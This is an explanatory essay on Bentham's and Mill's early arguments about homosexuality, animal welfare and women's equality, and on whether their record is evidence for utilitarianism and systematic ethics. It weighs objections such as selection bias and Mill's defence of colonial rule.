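# Bentham's and Mill's early moral views as evidence for systematic ethics

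## What Bentham and Mill argued about homosexuality, animals and women

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) were English philosophers and reformers, and the two best-known early advocates of utilitarianism, the view that acts and laws should be judged by their effect on the well-being of everyone they touch, with each counted equally. Around 1785 Bentham wrote a defence of decriminalising sex between men. In 1789 he published a plea for the legal protection of animals, and in 1869 Mill published a book arguing for the legal equality of women. Most of their contemporaries rejected these positions, but most people in Britain now hold something close to them, so some present-day philosophers cite the two men as evidence for systematic ethics, the practice of deriving moral judgments from a few general principles instead of from intuition or custom. The strength of this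 evidence depends partly on what Bentham and Mill actually wrote, which is in places narrower and odder than the usual one-line summaries.

Both men worked from what Bentham called the principle of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) describes this as approving of an action so far as it tends to increase the happiness of the people concerned, and disapproving so far as it tends to reduce it. Happiness here means pleasure and the absence of pain. Bentham trained as a barrister, gave up after a single brief, and spent the rest of his life applying the principle to law. Criminal law was an obvious target because punishment is itself pain and so needs a justification. On the reconstruction in Sverdlik's *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780* (2024), an act belongs in the criminal code only if it causes "mischief" and punishing it would prevent more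 mischief than the punishment inflicts. An act causes mischief if it lowers the total of happiness, either by hurting particular people or by spreading fear and risk through the community.

Mill grew up in this school of thought, as the son of Bentham's close collaborator. He later recalled that Bentham's classification of offences affected him deeply when he read it at about fifteen. He came to think that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which Bentham denied, but he kept happiness as the final standard.

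### *Offences Against One's Self*, about 1785

Sodomy had been a capital crime in England since the Buggery Act of 1533. Schofield (2024), in *Jeremy Bentham*, puts executions at an average of two a year in the thirty years after 1806, while other European states were relaxing their laws. France had decriminalised sodomy in 1791. A man who escaped the capital charge could still be pilloried for an attempt, and an angry crowd could kill him there. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard guide to English law, considered the crime worse than rape and thought that nature, reason and scripture all required the death penalty for it.

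Bentham begins *Offences Against One's Self* by saying that he has been "tormenting" himself for years to find a ground for punishing "paederasty" so severely, and that he can find none on the principle of utility. By "paederasty" he means sex between males generally. He then goes through the alleged harms of the offence one at a time.

Bentham argues that sex between men gives the participants pleasure and no pain. If one of them is unwilling, it is a different offence, a kind of rape. Nobody else has reason to be afraid, since only those who choose it take part. The example might lead others to do the same, but that is a danger only if the act itself does harm, and so far he has found none.

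Bentham disputes Montesquieu's claim that sex between men weakens them. He replies that a single act could hardly do so. The habit would have to weaken men more than ordinary sex does, and he knows of no physiological argument that it does. He turns instead to the Greeks and Romans, who practised it openly and were reputed to be stouter and braver than any modern nation. He cites the Theban band, an elite force of lovers, and notes that Julius Caesar passed for "a man of tolerable courage in his day".

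Voltaire made the population argument, that mankind would die out if everyone practised homosexuality. Bentham answers that food supply limits population, and that far less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity is enough to keep numbers up. Greece, where the practice was most visible, had so many people that it kept sending out colonies. Besides, anyone who accepted the argument would have to condemn celibacy first. If concern for population justified burning men for homosexuality, Bentham writes, then "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

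Bentham takes more seriously the charge that sex between men robs women of husbands. He says women's interests deserve exactly as much of the legislator's attention as men's. But European custom already forbids women any sex outside marriage, so the only women who could lose are those who would otherwise have married. He expects few of these, because men marry for children, family alliances, lifelong company and convenience, and the ancient authors who mention boys nearly always mention women more. He argues that a husband's affairs with men injure his wife only if they add to the infidelity he would have committed with women anyway. Even if women did lose something, he adds, it would not follow that punishment was right, since the penalty might do more harm than the offence, or a less harmful remedy might exist.

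Some of Bentham's arguments here are good, but others are only ingenious. His claim about Greek courage would not persuade a historian, and he also argues that legal sodomy might raise the birth rate by drawing surplus customers away from prostitutes. The structure of his case matters more than these individual arguments. He lists every alleged harm, asks what evidence would show it, and asks whether the law treats the same harm consistently elsewhere.

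Bentham argues that concern about harm cannot explain why the law punished sodomy so savagely. England punished it with death before it properly punished fraud or the malicious destruction of property, and at a time when a man who maimed another faced only prison and a fine. A legislator who cared about harm would have started with the obvious harms. Bentham concludes that the real motive was antipathy. People who felt physical disgust at the act mistook it for moral judgment, and philosophers and clergy who distrusted pleasure encouraged them. He compares the case to a man's liking for carrion, which he calls very extraordinary but of no concern to anyone who can go on eating fresh meat.

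Bentham concedes that if millions of people suffer real distress at the thought of sex between men, his own theory must count that distress as pain. He even adds that the pleasure the public takes in the punishment is a further reason for it. He replies that the distress rests on prejudice, so argument can reduce it, and that a state which punishes whatever people happen to hate has no clear place to stop. A Protestant who burned sodomites on that ground could not object to the Portuguese burning Jews. He also notes that public loathing is already a punishment, and a heavier one than the case could need. Sverdlik finds this the most delicate part of the essay. In his published work Bentham had claimed that the pleasure of watching an offender suffer never equals the offender's pain, which is believable for one spectator but much less so for a whole country, and he does not repeat the claim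 here. Besides a sum of pleasures and pains, his conclusion therefore depends on a prediction that this kind of hostility fades once people examine it, and on a worry about what governments do with a licence to punish the unpopular.

Bentham also has a practical objection to punishing sex between men. When both partners are willing, the act leaves no evidence, so anyone who has been alone with a man for a few minutes can accuse him. Robbers used the threat of an accusation to extort money, and innocent men paid.

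In the essay, Bentham argues against criminal punishment for homosexuality, but he does not claim that there is nothing wrong with it, let alone that gay couples deserve equal standing. He calls the practice an "abomination" and a "miserable taste", though Sverdlik allows that he may have used this language to protect himself, since he had thought about publishing. Bentham believed that the taste came mostly from shutting boys up together at school. Relying on the physicians of his day, he called masturbation "the most incontestably pernicious" of the sexual irregularities, but he opposed punishing it because it would be impossible to detect. Much of his ancient evidence concerns adolescent boys, and his only comment on age is that the misconduct of minors is a matter for domestic discipline.

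Bentham never published this argument. In March 1779 he asked the secretary of a Swiss society that was offering a prize for a penal code whether contestants should state their views on "crimes of impurity" openly. He had written his own down but was unsure about showing them to anyone. In his private notes, he worried that readers would take him for a homosexual, and Schofield (2014), in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?*, reports that Bentham thought publication would ruin his reputation. Withholding his reasons out of fear fit poorly with his plan for a penal code that would print the reasons for every law beside it, so that citizens would obey out of conviction.

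Sources disagree about when the essay was first published, apparently because two manuscripts have been confused. The catalogue note to a 2007 audio recording of *Offences Against One's Self* gives 1931. The correct date is 1978, when Louis Crompton edited the text for the *Journal of Homosexuality* and presented it as a first publication. Horváth (2008), in *Az ismeretlen Jeremy Bentham*, a Hungarian study of these writings, traces the earlier date to C. K. Ogden's printing in 1930–31 of a different text, "Offences Against Taste", which Bentham wrote between 1814 and 1818. The date of composition is also slightly uncertain. A catalogue of the manuscripts gives "about 1785", but Sverdlik points out that Bentham seems to have laid the penal code aside around 1782, so the essay could be a few years older.

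More of Bentham's later material came out in 2014 as *Of Sexual Irregularities, and Other Writings on Sexual Morality*, a volume of three essays. In them he no longer treats the subject as just a part of the penal code. He attacks the religious basis of sexual morality, reads the story of Sodom as a condemnation of gang rape, and argues that the law should leave all consensual sex alone. He had also read Malthus on overpopulation, so the old objection about the birth rate now worked in his favour, because sex that produces no children adds nobody to feed. Schofield also reports that Bentham defends infanticide by desperate unmarried mothers.

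England carried out its last hangings for sodomy in 1835, and Parliament removed the death penalty for it in 1861. In 1967 Parliament legalised private acts between two consenting men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. Scotland followed in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982. Bentham had argued for decriminalisation about 180 years before the 1967 reform, but his essay was not published until 1978, so it cannot have contributed to that reform.

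### The footnote on animals, 1789

Bentham's remarks on animals are much shorter, and he did publish them, in a footnote to the last chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (mostly printed in 1780 and published in 1789). The chapter is about how far the law should reach into private conduct, and in the footnote Bentham considers whose interests the law should take into account at all.

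He starts from slavery. In many places the law still treated slaves as English law treated animals, as things with no claim of their own. The French, he says, have already seen that a black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. One day people may see that the number of legs, the hairiness of the skin or the possession of a tail is no better a reason. (He hopes that animals will acquire "rights", and since he thought natural rights were nonsense, he means rights that legislators create.)

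Bentham considers whether reason or speech could decide which beings count morally. He points out that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a human infant of a day, a week or even a month. Anyone who excludes animals for lacking reason must therefore exclude babies too, or admit that reason is not the test. His often-quoted conclusion, reproduced in the Animal Rights Library's *A Utilitarian View*, is that the question is not whether animals can reason or talk, "but, Can they suffer?" Philosophers now call this position sentientism, the view that any being able to feel pleasure or pain counts morally.

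Many versions of the quotation add a line in which Bentham asks why the law should refuse its protection to "any sensitive being" and foresees a time when humanity will extend its mantle over everything that breathes. BLTC Research, for example, prints the whole as a single passage from the *Introduction*. The added line comes instead from a discussion of indirect ways of preventing crime in *Principles of Penal Law*, a text that editors put together from Bentham's manuscripts. The sentiment is his, but the joined version makes the 1789 footnote sound more sweeping than it is.

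In the same footnote, Bentham accepts killing animals for food. He argues that people are better off for eating them and that the animals are never worse off for being dead. He adds that animals do not dread death in advance as humans do, and that slaughter can be quicker than a natural death. But he objects to tormenting them. Sverdlik describes an unfinished manuscript of three and a half pages in which Bentham outlines a law against cruelty to animals. The law would forbid "wantonly" hurting or worrying any creature that can feel pain, including birds, fish and insects. It would permit moderate chastisement, work, slaughter for food, self-defence, and experiments that add to medical or other knowledge. Two of his three reasons for the law concern people: cruelty to animals trains men for cruelty to humans, and cattle that drovers have maddened do damage in the streets. The third is the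 suffering of the animals themselves.

Sverdlik thinks that Bentham was wrong about killing animals by his own principles. If pleasure is the only good, then a painless death still deprives a healthy cow of all the pleasure of the years it would have lived, even if it didn't foresee its death. Bentham recognized this kind of loss when he wrote about property and trusts, where he counts it as a wrong to stop someone from receiving a future benefit. He did not follow his principle to its conclusion for animals, and in this he was like nearly everyone around him.

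The law changed sooner on animal cruelty than on sodomy. Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, thirty-three years after the footnote and within Bentham's lifetime. An act of 1835 extended protection to dogs and other domestic animals and banned baiting and cockfighting. Farming animals for slaughter is still legal, as Bentham thought it should be.

### *The Subjection of Women*, 1869

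Bentham privately thought that only prejudice kept women from voting, but in public he said that they should wait until all men had the vote. In 1867, when many men still could not vote, Mill moved in Parliament to replace the word "man" with "person" in the bill that extended the vote, and 73 members supported him. Two years later he published *The Subjection of Women*, which he had drafted some years earlier and which owes much to the ideas of his late wife, Harriet Taylor Mill. At that time a married woman's earnings and movable property generally belonged to her husband, he had legal custody of their children, and universities and most professions did not admit women.

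Mill opens *The Subjection of Women* by claiming that the legal subordination of one sex to the other is wrong in itself and a chief obstacle to human improvement, and that "a principle of perfect equality" should replace it.

Mill expects readers to defend male rule by saying that it is universal. He says this would be a fair defence if societies had tried other arrangements, such as government by women or by both sexes equally, and had settled on male rule because it worked best, but none ever did. Because men were stronger, each woman was in the power of some man, and the law later turned this physical fact into a right. Slavery and absolute monarchy began in the same way, and they too looked natural to those who benefited. Women's apparent acceptance of their position doesn't prove much either. Men want affection from women as well as obedience, so they have used the whole of education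 to teach girls that it is in their character to submit. Many women did not accept their position, and thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote.

Mill next argues that nobody can know the nature of women, because nobody has seen women except under subjection. He compares them to a tree grown half in a vapour bath and half in the snow, whose owner believes it grows that way naturally. This argument undermines confident claims of equal talent as much as claims of inferiority, and Mill does not always keep to it. Later in the book he describes women as quick, practical and intuitive, though he says he is describing them as they have so far been.

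Mill's case against legal bans does not depend on settling what women are able to do. If women cannot do a certain job, nobody needs to forbid it. If they can do it, but less well than men, competition will keep most of them out. If some can do it as well or better, a ban wrongs those women and deprives everyone else of their work. The ban has no benefit in any of these cases. The argument assumes that employers and voters can tell good candidates from bad ones, but Mill's opponents already assumed that about men.

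Some people feared that women with other choices would refuse to marry. Mill thought this a damaging admission for a man to make, since it implied that marriage was so bad for women that they would accept it only if they had no alternative. He compared the reasoning to the slaveholders' argument that workers had to be forced to grow cotton because it was needed and free workers would not grow it for the wages offered. His chapter on marriage is the angriest in the book. He wrote that a wife was in one respect worse off than a female slave in a Christian country, because the slave had an acknowledged right to refuse her master, while a husband could legally force sex on his wife. Mill granted that most husbands behaved far better than the law required, but the law gave brutal husbands the same power.

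In the last chapter of *The Subjection of Women*, Mill asks, as a utilitarian, what good would come of equality between the sexes, and he answers that nearly everybody would gain. Society would have about twice as many minds to draw on for its higher work. Boys would no longer grow up believing that they outrank half the human race without having earned it. Husbands and wives could be friends. Women would have their freedom, which Mill ranks among the first needs of human beings after food and clothing.

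Mill was less radical about what women would do with that freedom. He thought that a woman who marries generally chooses running a household as her main responsibility, much as a man chooses a profession. He considered it most suitable, in ordinary cases, for the husband to earn and the wife to run the home, and he did not think it desirable, in an otherwise just society, for wives to add to the family income. He wanted exceptions for women with a strong vocation, and he insisted that every woman should have the power to earn. But he never asked whether this division of labour was itself one of the customs that no society had tested against an alternative.

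Women gained legal equality in stages. Acts of 1870 and 1882 gave married women control of their earnings and then of their property. Women over thirty who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and the professions opened to women in 1919. Women could vote on the same terms as men from 1928, fifty-nine years after Mill's book. Mill was much further ahead of the law on forced sex in marriage, since the English courts did not abolish a husband's immunity for raping his wife until 1991.

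## The case that their record supports systematic ethics

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, thinks that the moral views of Bentham and Mill are evidence for utilitarianism, the theory behind them. He made the argument in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Scientists judge a theory largely by its predictions, he says, and philosophers can similarly judge a moral theory by how its founders' boldest departures from the common sense of their day look now, though the sample is much smaller. On women, sex and animals, Bentham and Mill do well by this test, while Immanuel Kant, whose ethics is the main rival to theirs, does badly. MacAskill grants that Bentham and Mill were wrong about colonialism, but he thinks that a theory which has usually improved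 on common sense may well continue to do so.

MacAskill finds this track-record argument very compelling, but he doesn't rely on it alone, since he thinks there are at least half a dozen strong arguments for utilitarianism. He still puts only about even odds on consequentialism, the wider family of views on which an act's results determine whether it is right, because so many philosophers remain unpersuaded.

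Other writers use the same history for slightly different purposes. Markovits, in *Utilitarianism*, a series of online lectures, lists eleven causes that Bentham took up, from divorce to prison reform. Although she is not a utilitarian, she thinks Bentham was ahead of his time largely because he was one, and she counts this heavily in the theory's favour. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, writes that the classical utilitarians' arguments against slavery, cruelty to animals, the subordination of women and the criminalisation of homosexuality "carried the day". This claim about influence can't be true of Bentham's arguments on homosexuality, because his essay stayed in manuscript until after the law had changed. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, calls the theory a reforming impulse in *Peter Singer on How to Reduce Suffering* (2021), an interview on The Good Fight podcast, and values it because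 it moves people to act.

*Introduction to Utilitarianism*, the opening chapter of an online textbook that MacAskill helped create, is more careful. It concedes that history "cannot directly tell us" which moral theory is correct, but takes the record as a sign of something healthy in utilitarian ideas and advises readers to check their own views against those ideas. The textbook's *Glossary* is less cautious and lists the track record among the arguments for utilitarianism.

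People have drawn at least four conclusions from Bentham's and Mill's record: that utilitarianism is true, that it is closer to the truth than its rivals, that it is a good guide to decisions, and that the people it attracts tend to judge well. Some of these are much easier to support than others.

### Why early agreement counts for more

Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019), a blog post about MacAskill's interview, explains why the timing of a theory's right answers matters. Suppose a philosopher builds a moral theory in 2019 and notices that it implies women should not vote. He will change the theory, with an ad hoc patch if he has to, because everyone around him knows the implication is wrong. The finished theory may then give the right answer only because he copied it. A philosopher in 1789 whose theory implied that women should vote would have been tempted to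 patch it the other way, because his readers would have held that implication against it. If he left the implication alone and it turned out to be right, either he was lucky or his theory contained some insight into morality.

Bentham gave way to this pressure in his published work, but in his private papers he left the theory's conclusions unchanged.

A made-up example shows how much the date matters. Suppose that in 1789 a theory with real moral insight had a 50% chance of implying that women should vote, and a theory with none had a 5% chance. Finding this implication in a theory from 1789 would then multiply the odds that the theory has insight by ten (0.5 divided by 0.05). In 2019 nearly every theory has the implication, with or without insight, so the multiplier is close to one. Several early successes would together give a large multiplier, but only if they were independent of each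 other. Bentham's were not, because the same habit of asking who actually gets hurt lay behind most of them.

The comparison with science is also loose. *On the Philosophical Foundations of EA*, a critical essay on the same interview, points out that a moral theory is about what people ought to value and doesn't predict what they will value, so it isn't weakened if its conclusions never catch on. Bentham's views therefore count in his favour only if they were right, and people today can judge that only by their own moral beliefs. The essay argues that this is awkward for MacAskill, because he also thinks some of those beliefs are probably abominable.

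Answering "I don't know" is not much use here. A partial reply is that a person can be nearly certain that women should vote and still suspect that something else he accepts is terrible. The drawback is that Bentham and Mill can be scored only on settled questions. Bentham thought that a painless death does an animal no harm, for example, and nobody can yet say whether he was right.

### How a few principles might resist local prejudice

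In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how a moral theory could get ahead of the society around it. He starts from the failures of common-sense morality, the intuitions that people absorb from their own society. People who relied on it have approved of slavery, wife-beating and hanging men for homosexuality. Today's intuitions are different, but people acquire them in the same way, so he sees little reason to expect them to be free of such errors. He wants an ethics that will still look good after much more moral progress, and he rests it on three pillars.

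One pillar is systematic ethics, which Karnofsky calls "systemization". Intuitions about particular cases go wrong when people believe what suits them or what their neighbours believe, mistake revulsion for moral judgment, or get confused by a complicated situation. Nobody can check thousands of separate intuitions for these faults, but someone who derives his views from two or three principles can examine those principles closely and choose ones that don't seem to depend on the conventions of his time. Bentham's essay on sex between men is a good example of this method working.

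Karnofsky also compares ethics with science and law. People can guess fairly well how a vase will fall off a desk, but they need the law of gravitation for unfamiliar cases. Legal systems use explicit rules partly to keep a judge's moods and interests from affecting the verdict.

These comparisons are weaker than the point about scrutiny. Physicists can check gravitation against observations, but the nearest thing to an observation in ethics is an intuition about a case, and Karnofsky wants to be able to overrule those. In law, the statute against sodomy was also an explicit rule, and English judges had been applying it for two and a half centuries when Bentham wrote. Relying on few principles is also risky, because a bad principle spoils every judgment that follows from it, whereas a bad intuition about one case spoils only that judgment.

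Karnofsky calls his second pillar "thin utilitarianism". It draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that one uncertain prospect is morally better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. *Introduction: Moral Methodology & Reflective Equilibrium*, the textbook's chapter on arguments for utilitarianism, also defends this idea. Combined with the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, it implies that the moral value of an outcome has to be a weighted sum of how well it goes for each person. Any two benefits then have a fixed rate of exchange, so sparing enough people a speck of dust in the eye is worth more than saving a life.

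Karnofsky accepts that implication but leaves out much else that people associate with utilitarianism. He does not assume that pleasure is the only good, and he keeps some rules, such as not deceiving people, whatever the theory implies. He mainly wants to use the theory for questions like where to give money. The remaining pillar is sentientism, and he quotes Bentham's footnote to support it.

### Whether the record shows that utilitarianism is true

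Vacchablogga sets out the most ambitious version of the argument in premises:

1. Many of the early utilitarians' bold moral claims are true.
2. The best explanation for this is that utilitarianism is true.
3. So utilitarianism is probably true.

Hardly anyone now disputes the first premise, but the second is harder to defend. Bentham and Mill can't have copied their claims from the accepted morality of their day, and luck is a poor explanation for so many successes. But a false theory can still contain a good deal of truth. Perhaps results are all that matter, but happiness is only one of several good things. Or perhaps there are side-constraints (limits on what a person may do even for a good result), and these made no difference because giving women the vote violates nobody's rights. A utilitarian could tolerate either explanation, since both leave utilitarianism close to the truth.

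A more serious objection is that utilitarianism is badly wrong in general but right to reject arbitrary distinctions between groups of people. Rejecting those distinctions would have been enough to turn Bentham and Mill against the sexism of their time. Vacchablogga admits that this doesn't explain everything, since opposing the death penalty has nothing to do with distinctions between groups. A critic could explain each remaining success separately, but the more explanations he needs, the better a single theory that covers them all looks.

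The critic needs only two principles to explain the three texts on homosexuality, animals and women. The first, that we should reject arbitrary distinctions, explains Mill's book on women and Bentham's footnote on animals well. It explains the essay on sex between men less well, because most of that essay is about harm. For that, the critic has to add the principle that the state should not punish people for acts that hurt nobody. Someone who believes in rights and rejects utilitarianism can accept both principles.

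Neither principle involves aggregation, which means adding up everyone's gains and losses and letting small gains to many people outweigh a heavy loss to a few. Critics find this part of utilitarianism the hardest to accept, and the three texts barely test it. Mill argues that barring women from work benefits nobody, and Bentham argues that sex between men harms nobody, so neither has much to weigh on the other side. When Bentham does have to count the public's distress at sex between men, the total threatens to count against his conclusion. The record therefore supports impartiality and attention to real harm much better than it supports aggregation. Even the textbook's case for widening moral concern stops short of supporting aggregation. The textbook argues from past atrocities to concern for every sentient being, and accepts that a believer in side-constraints could agree.

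### Whether it is nearer the truth than its rivals

A utilitarian might claim only that utilitarianism is closer to the truth than Kant's theory. Vacchablogga thinks this would plausibly follow if the early utilitarians' bold claims were better than Kant's, but objects that MacAskill compared the utilitarians' greatest successes with Kant's worst failures.

Even a fair comparison in which utilitarians did better than Kantians could mislead, because Kantian ethics is less precise than utilitarianism and leaves more to the judgment of the person applying it. This gives the prejudices of the time more influence, so a Kantian might reach worse conclusions than a utilitarian despite starting from a better theory.

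*On the Philosophical Foundations of EA* objects to judging theories by their founders. Newton believed in alchemy, and nobody holds that against his mechanics. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian philosopher, believes that people ought to be vegan, while Bentham thought it permissible to kill animals for food. This is a good objection to counting opinions that a philosopher merely happened to hold, but it is weaker against opinions he derived from his theory, and Bentham's essay on sex between men shows the derivation step by step. The same test should apply to his failures, so if Sverdlik is right that Bentham's acceptance of killing animals conflicts with his own principles, the mistake is Bentham's and not utilitarianism's.

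### Whether it is a good guide to decisions

Dung (2025), in *Track Record Arguments in Normative Ethics*, argues that a good record can in principle support using an ethical theory as a guide to important decisions, while arguments for the theory's truth face additional obstacles. The difference makes sense because a guide has to give good answers, but its user doesn't need to know why it does. A sailor, for example, can navigate by the stars as if the sky turned round the earth. If utilitarianism helped Bentham only by making him ignore arbitrary distinctions, then someone who follows it now will probably ignore them too, so the rival explanations weaken the case for using it as a guide much less than the case for its truth.

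They still limit where we can trust the guide. If aggregation mattered little in the old cases, then success in those cases is weak evidence about a decision that depends entirely on aggregation.

A further argument, that utilitarianism is true because believing it has good results, is circular. It assumes that results are the test of a moral theory, which consequentialists believe and their opponents deny. Judging the record by Kantian standards would avoid this problem. Kantian principles arguably require free speech, the abolition of slavery and decent treatment of animals, even if Kant himself fell short of them, so the early utilitarians would do well by those standards. But then Kantianism also prescribes the views that people admire in Bentham and Mill, so the record supports it at least as much as it supports utilitarianism.

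The circularity matters less when a utilitarian uses the record to defend the theory. Some critics argue that utilitarianism defeats itself in practice, because people who feel free to calculate will drop the ordinary rules that stop them from hurting others, and so produce worse results by their own standard. Since these critics accept that standard for the sake of argument, a utilitarian can fairly reply that Bentham and Mill used the theory to oppose harms that most people around them accepted. This reply does not answer critics who think that utilitarianism would sometimes approve of terrible acts, and that such acts would be wrong however good the results.

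Singer's point about motivation is also compatible with the theory being false. Members of totalitarian parties have often been highly motivated, and wrong.

### Whether the people it attracts judge well

In a footnote, Karnofsky agrees with a critic that the track record is "far from a slam dunk", and that utilitarians could have been ahead of their time without utilitarianism deserving the credit. But he thinks the record may at least show that the kind of people drawn to utilitarianism and sentientism also tend to make moral judgments ahead of their time. If so, the judgments of such people today deserve serious weight.

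This assumes very little about utilitarianism itself, but it does assume that the theory's followers today closely resemble its early ones. Bentham applied the theory to a subject he thought could ruin him. A student who picks it up in a university course, or from friends who already believe it, is doing something much easier and may be a different sort of person. Mill is a doubtful example even for his own period, since he grew up among utilitarians and hardly had to be drawn to the theory.

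Temperament could still link systematic ethics to Bentham's and Mill's early moral views. The textbook suggests that people who like systematic theorising are more likely to become utilitarians than people who stay close to common sense. Someone who trusts argument over custom will often disagree with custom, and he will be mistaken when custom is right. To know whether he judges well, one would have to count these mistakes as well as the cases where he was ahead of his time.

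### Surprising conclusions about animals and digital minds

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, argues that since many people now accept utilitarian conclusions that surprised people in the past, nobody should be too surprised if utilitarianism has surprising implications today. This is a decent reason to hear an argument out but not much of a reason to believe its conclusion, because plenty of moral ideas that shocked people in the past were as bad as they seemed.

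Karnofsky takes this approach to farm animals. If animals can feel pleasure and suffering, their interests should have some weight, and billions of them live in terrible conditions on factory farms. Reducing that suffering could matter more than many causes that feel more urgent. He finds this conclusion uncomfortable, but on reflection he suspects that much of his discomfort comes from not wanting to seem weird and from reluctance to care about creatures very different from himself. He would apply the same standard to digital people and to reinforcement learners (AI systems that learn from rewards) if they can feel pleasure and suffering. He does not fully endorse the resulting ethics, and in practice compromises between it and common sense.

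Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, warn that principles like these could make human interests a low priority. If moral concern should be proportional to the capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has even a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly ten billion billion insects would together count for as much as ten trillion people. A reader has to either accept that conclusion or reject the principle.

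## Whether the record is a fair sample

Every conclusion drawn from Bentham's and Mill's record assumes that the two men were typical early utilitarians, and that homosexuality, animals and women are typical of the subjects they wrote about. If later writers remembered or chose the men or the subjects because the men's views look good now, the argument suffers from selection bias, which means drawing a conclusion from cases selected because they fit it.

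### Famous utilitarians and forgotten ones

James Fitzjames Stephen (1829–1894), an English lawyer and later a judge, is an awkward case for the view that utilitarianism led naturally to women's equality. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to an edition of his best-known book, traces his utilitarianism to Bentham. In June 1869 Stephen reviewed Mill's new book in *Mr. Mill on the Subjection of Women*, which a blog reposted in 2017. He thought the question to ask about any law is "whether or not it contributes to the public interest". Mill could have agreed with that, but Stephen used it to defend the subjection of women.

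Stephen argued that laws are stable only when they match the real distribution of power. He thought that men are stronger than women, and that if the law ignores this, men will use their strength in harsher ways. He also thought that most women liked the existing arrangement, and that Mill's reform would destroy the peace of every household. Mill had already answered that men train women to like it. Stephen didn't see why that mattered, since nobody has a reason to object to a relationship when both sides are content with it. This argument is hard to answer for a utilitarian who counts people's satisfactions without asking how they were formed.

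Stephen's critics wondered how much of a utilitarian he was. The Spectator, reviewing his *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* in June 1873, placed him in "Bentham's own school" but complained that he would impose his own ideal of life on people even where it made them less happy. James Mill, John Stuart's father and Bentham's disciple, is a clearer example. He rejected women's equality in his *Essay on Government* of 1820, as Turner (2023) points out in *John Stuart Mill*.

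Perhaps Bentham and the younger Mill are famous partly because their causes won. An invented example shows how much this could skew the sample. Suppose 4 of 20 utilitarian writers were ahead of their time, meaning that most contemporaries rejected their moral views but most people in their society now accept them. Each of these 4 has an 80% chance of staying famous, and each of the others has a 20% chance. On average, 3.2 of the 4 and 3.2 of the other 16 stay famous, so half of the famous utilitarians were ahead of their time, although only a fifth of the whole group were.

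This doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison with Kantians. If there were also 20 Kantians, 4 of them ahead of their time, and they became famous in the same way, half of the remembered Kantians would be ahead of their time too. Both schools would look better than they were by the same amount. But suppose people remember Kantians for their theories of knowledge, and 32% of them stay famous whatever they thought about women or animals. Then only a fifth of the remembered Kantians would be ahead of their time, and the utilitarians would look two and a half times as good even though the two schools were equally good. Something like this may be true of Kant himself, who would be famous for the *Critique of Pure Reason* even if he had never written about ethics.

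The best reply is that these successes did not make either man famous. Bentham's essay on homosexuality stayed in manuscript until 1978. Mill made his name in the 1840s with books on logic and political economy, and when he died in 1873 the newspaper *The Standard* still called his support for women's equality a "craze". Being right did not guarantee fame either. William Thompson, another follower of Bentham, and Anna Doyle Wheeler published a book-length attack on the subjection of women in 1825, forty-four years before Mill's, and far fewer people have heard of them.

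This reply works better for Bentham and Mill than for Bentham's essay. Bentham left a huge number of manuscript pages, and scholars published the essay only after English law had moved toward his view. Anyone who searches that many pages for ideas that now look good will probably find some.

### What the usual list leaves out

Mill worked for thirty-five years in the London office of the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. He drafted policy dispatches there but never visited India. He believed that "backward" peoples could need a period of "vigorous despotism" under a more advanced country before they were ready to govern themselves.

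According to Turner, Mill thought foreign rule was justified only if it was temporary and brought self-government sooner. Neither racial superiority, which Mill denied, nor the ruling country's profit could justify it. He was appalled by the massacres the British carried out in response to the Indian rebellion of 1857, and he later led a campaign to hold Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, to account for his treatment of Black Jamaicans during a rebellion. The campaign was one reason Mill lost his seat in Parliament. Turner still concludes that Mill's defence of colonial rule in India "blights an otherwise forward-thinking record".

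Mill's view of India belongs on the record because he reached it by utilitarian reasoning. He argued that the benefit to the people governed justified the despotism. He went wrong mainly about the facts. In his book on women he insisted that nobody can know what people are capable of while others hold them in subjection, but he judged what Indians were capable of while Britain ruled them.

MacAskill concedes that Bentham and Mill were wrong about colonialism, but grouping them together is only partly fair. In *Bentham and the Development of the British Critique of Colonialism*, Cain (2011) credits Bentham with arguably the greatest single contribution to the radical case against colonies. In "Emancipate Your Colonies!", written for the French revolutionary government in 1793, Bentham argued that colonies cost more than they earned and led to wars, and that nobody could justly govern people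 thousands of miles away whose interests he didn't share. He also noted that British trade with America had grown since independence.

But Bentham made exceptions. In the same work he thought that India would be better off under British government, though he wanted Indians to take part in it, and a few years later he said the same of Egypt. He also came to see emigration as a remedy for overpopulation, and in 1831 he drew up a plan for settling Australia. He expected the colony to become as densely populated as Europe. So he was ahead of his time on self-government for European settlers, but much less so on colonial rule over other peoples.

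Bentham's record on slavery is also mixed. *Did he though?*, a post on the blog Butterflies and Wheels, quotes a review of an article by the Bentham scholar Fred Rosen. Bentham favoured gradual over immediate emancipation, and critics object that he weighed slave owners' security of property against the claims of equality. Rosen thinks Bentham's position was more sophisticated and more plausible than they allow. Another post on the blog quotes an article about a letter of 1789, in which Bentham opposed paying any compensation to slave traders.

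Bentham's work on prisons can count as a success or a failure, depending on who judges it. He spent years trying to get his Panopticon built, a circular prison in which an unseen inspector could watch any inmate at any time. Critics now treat the design as a blueprint for intrusive surveillance, but Markovits counts prison reform among the causes on which Bentham was ahead of his time.

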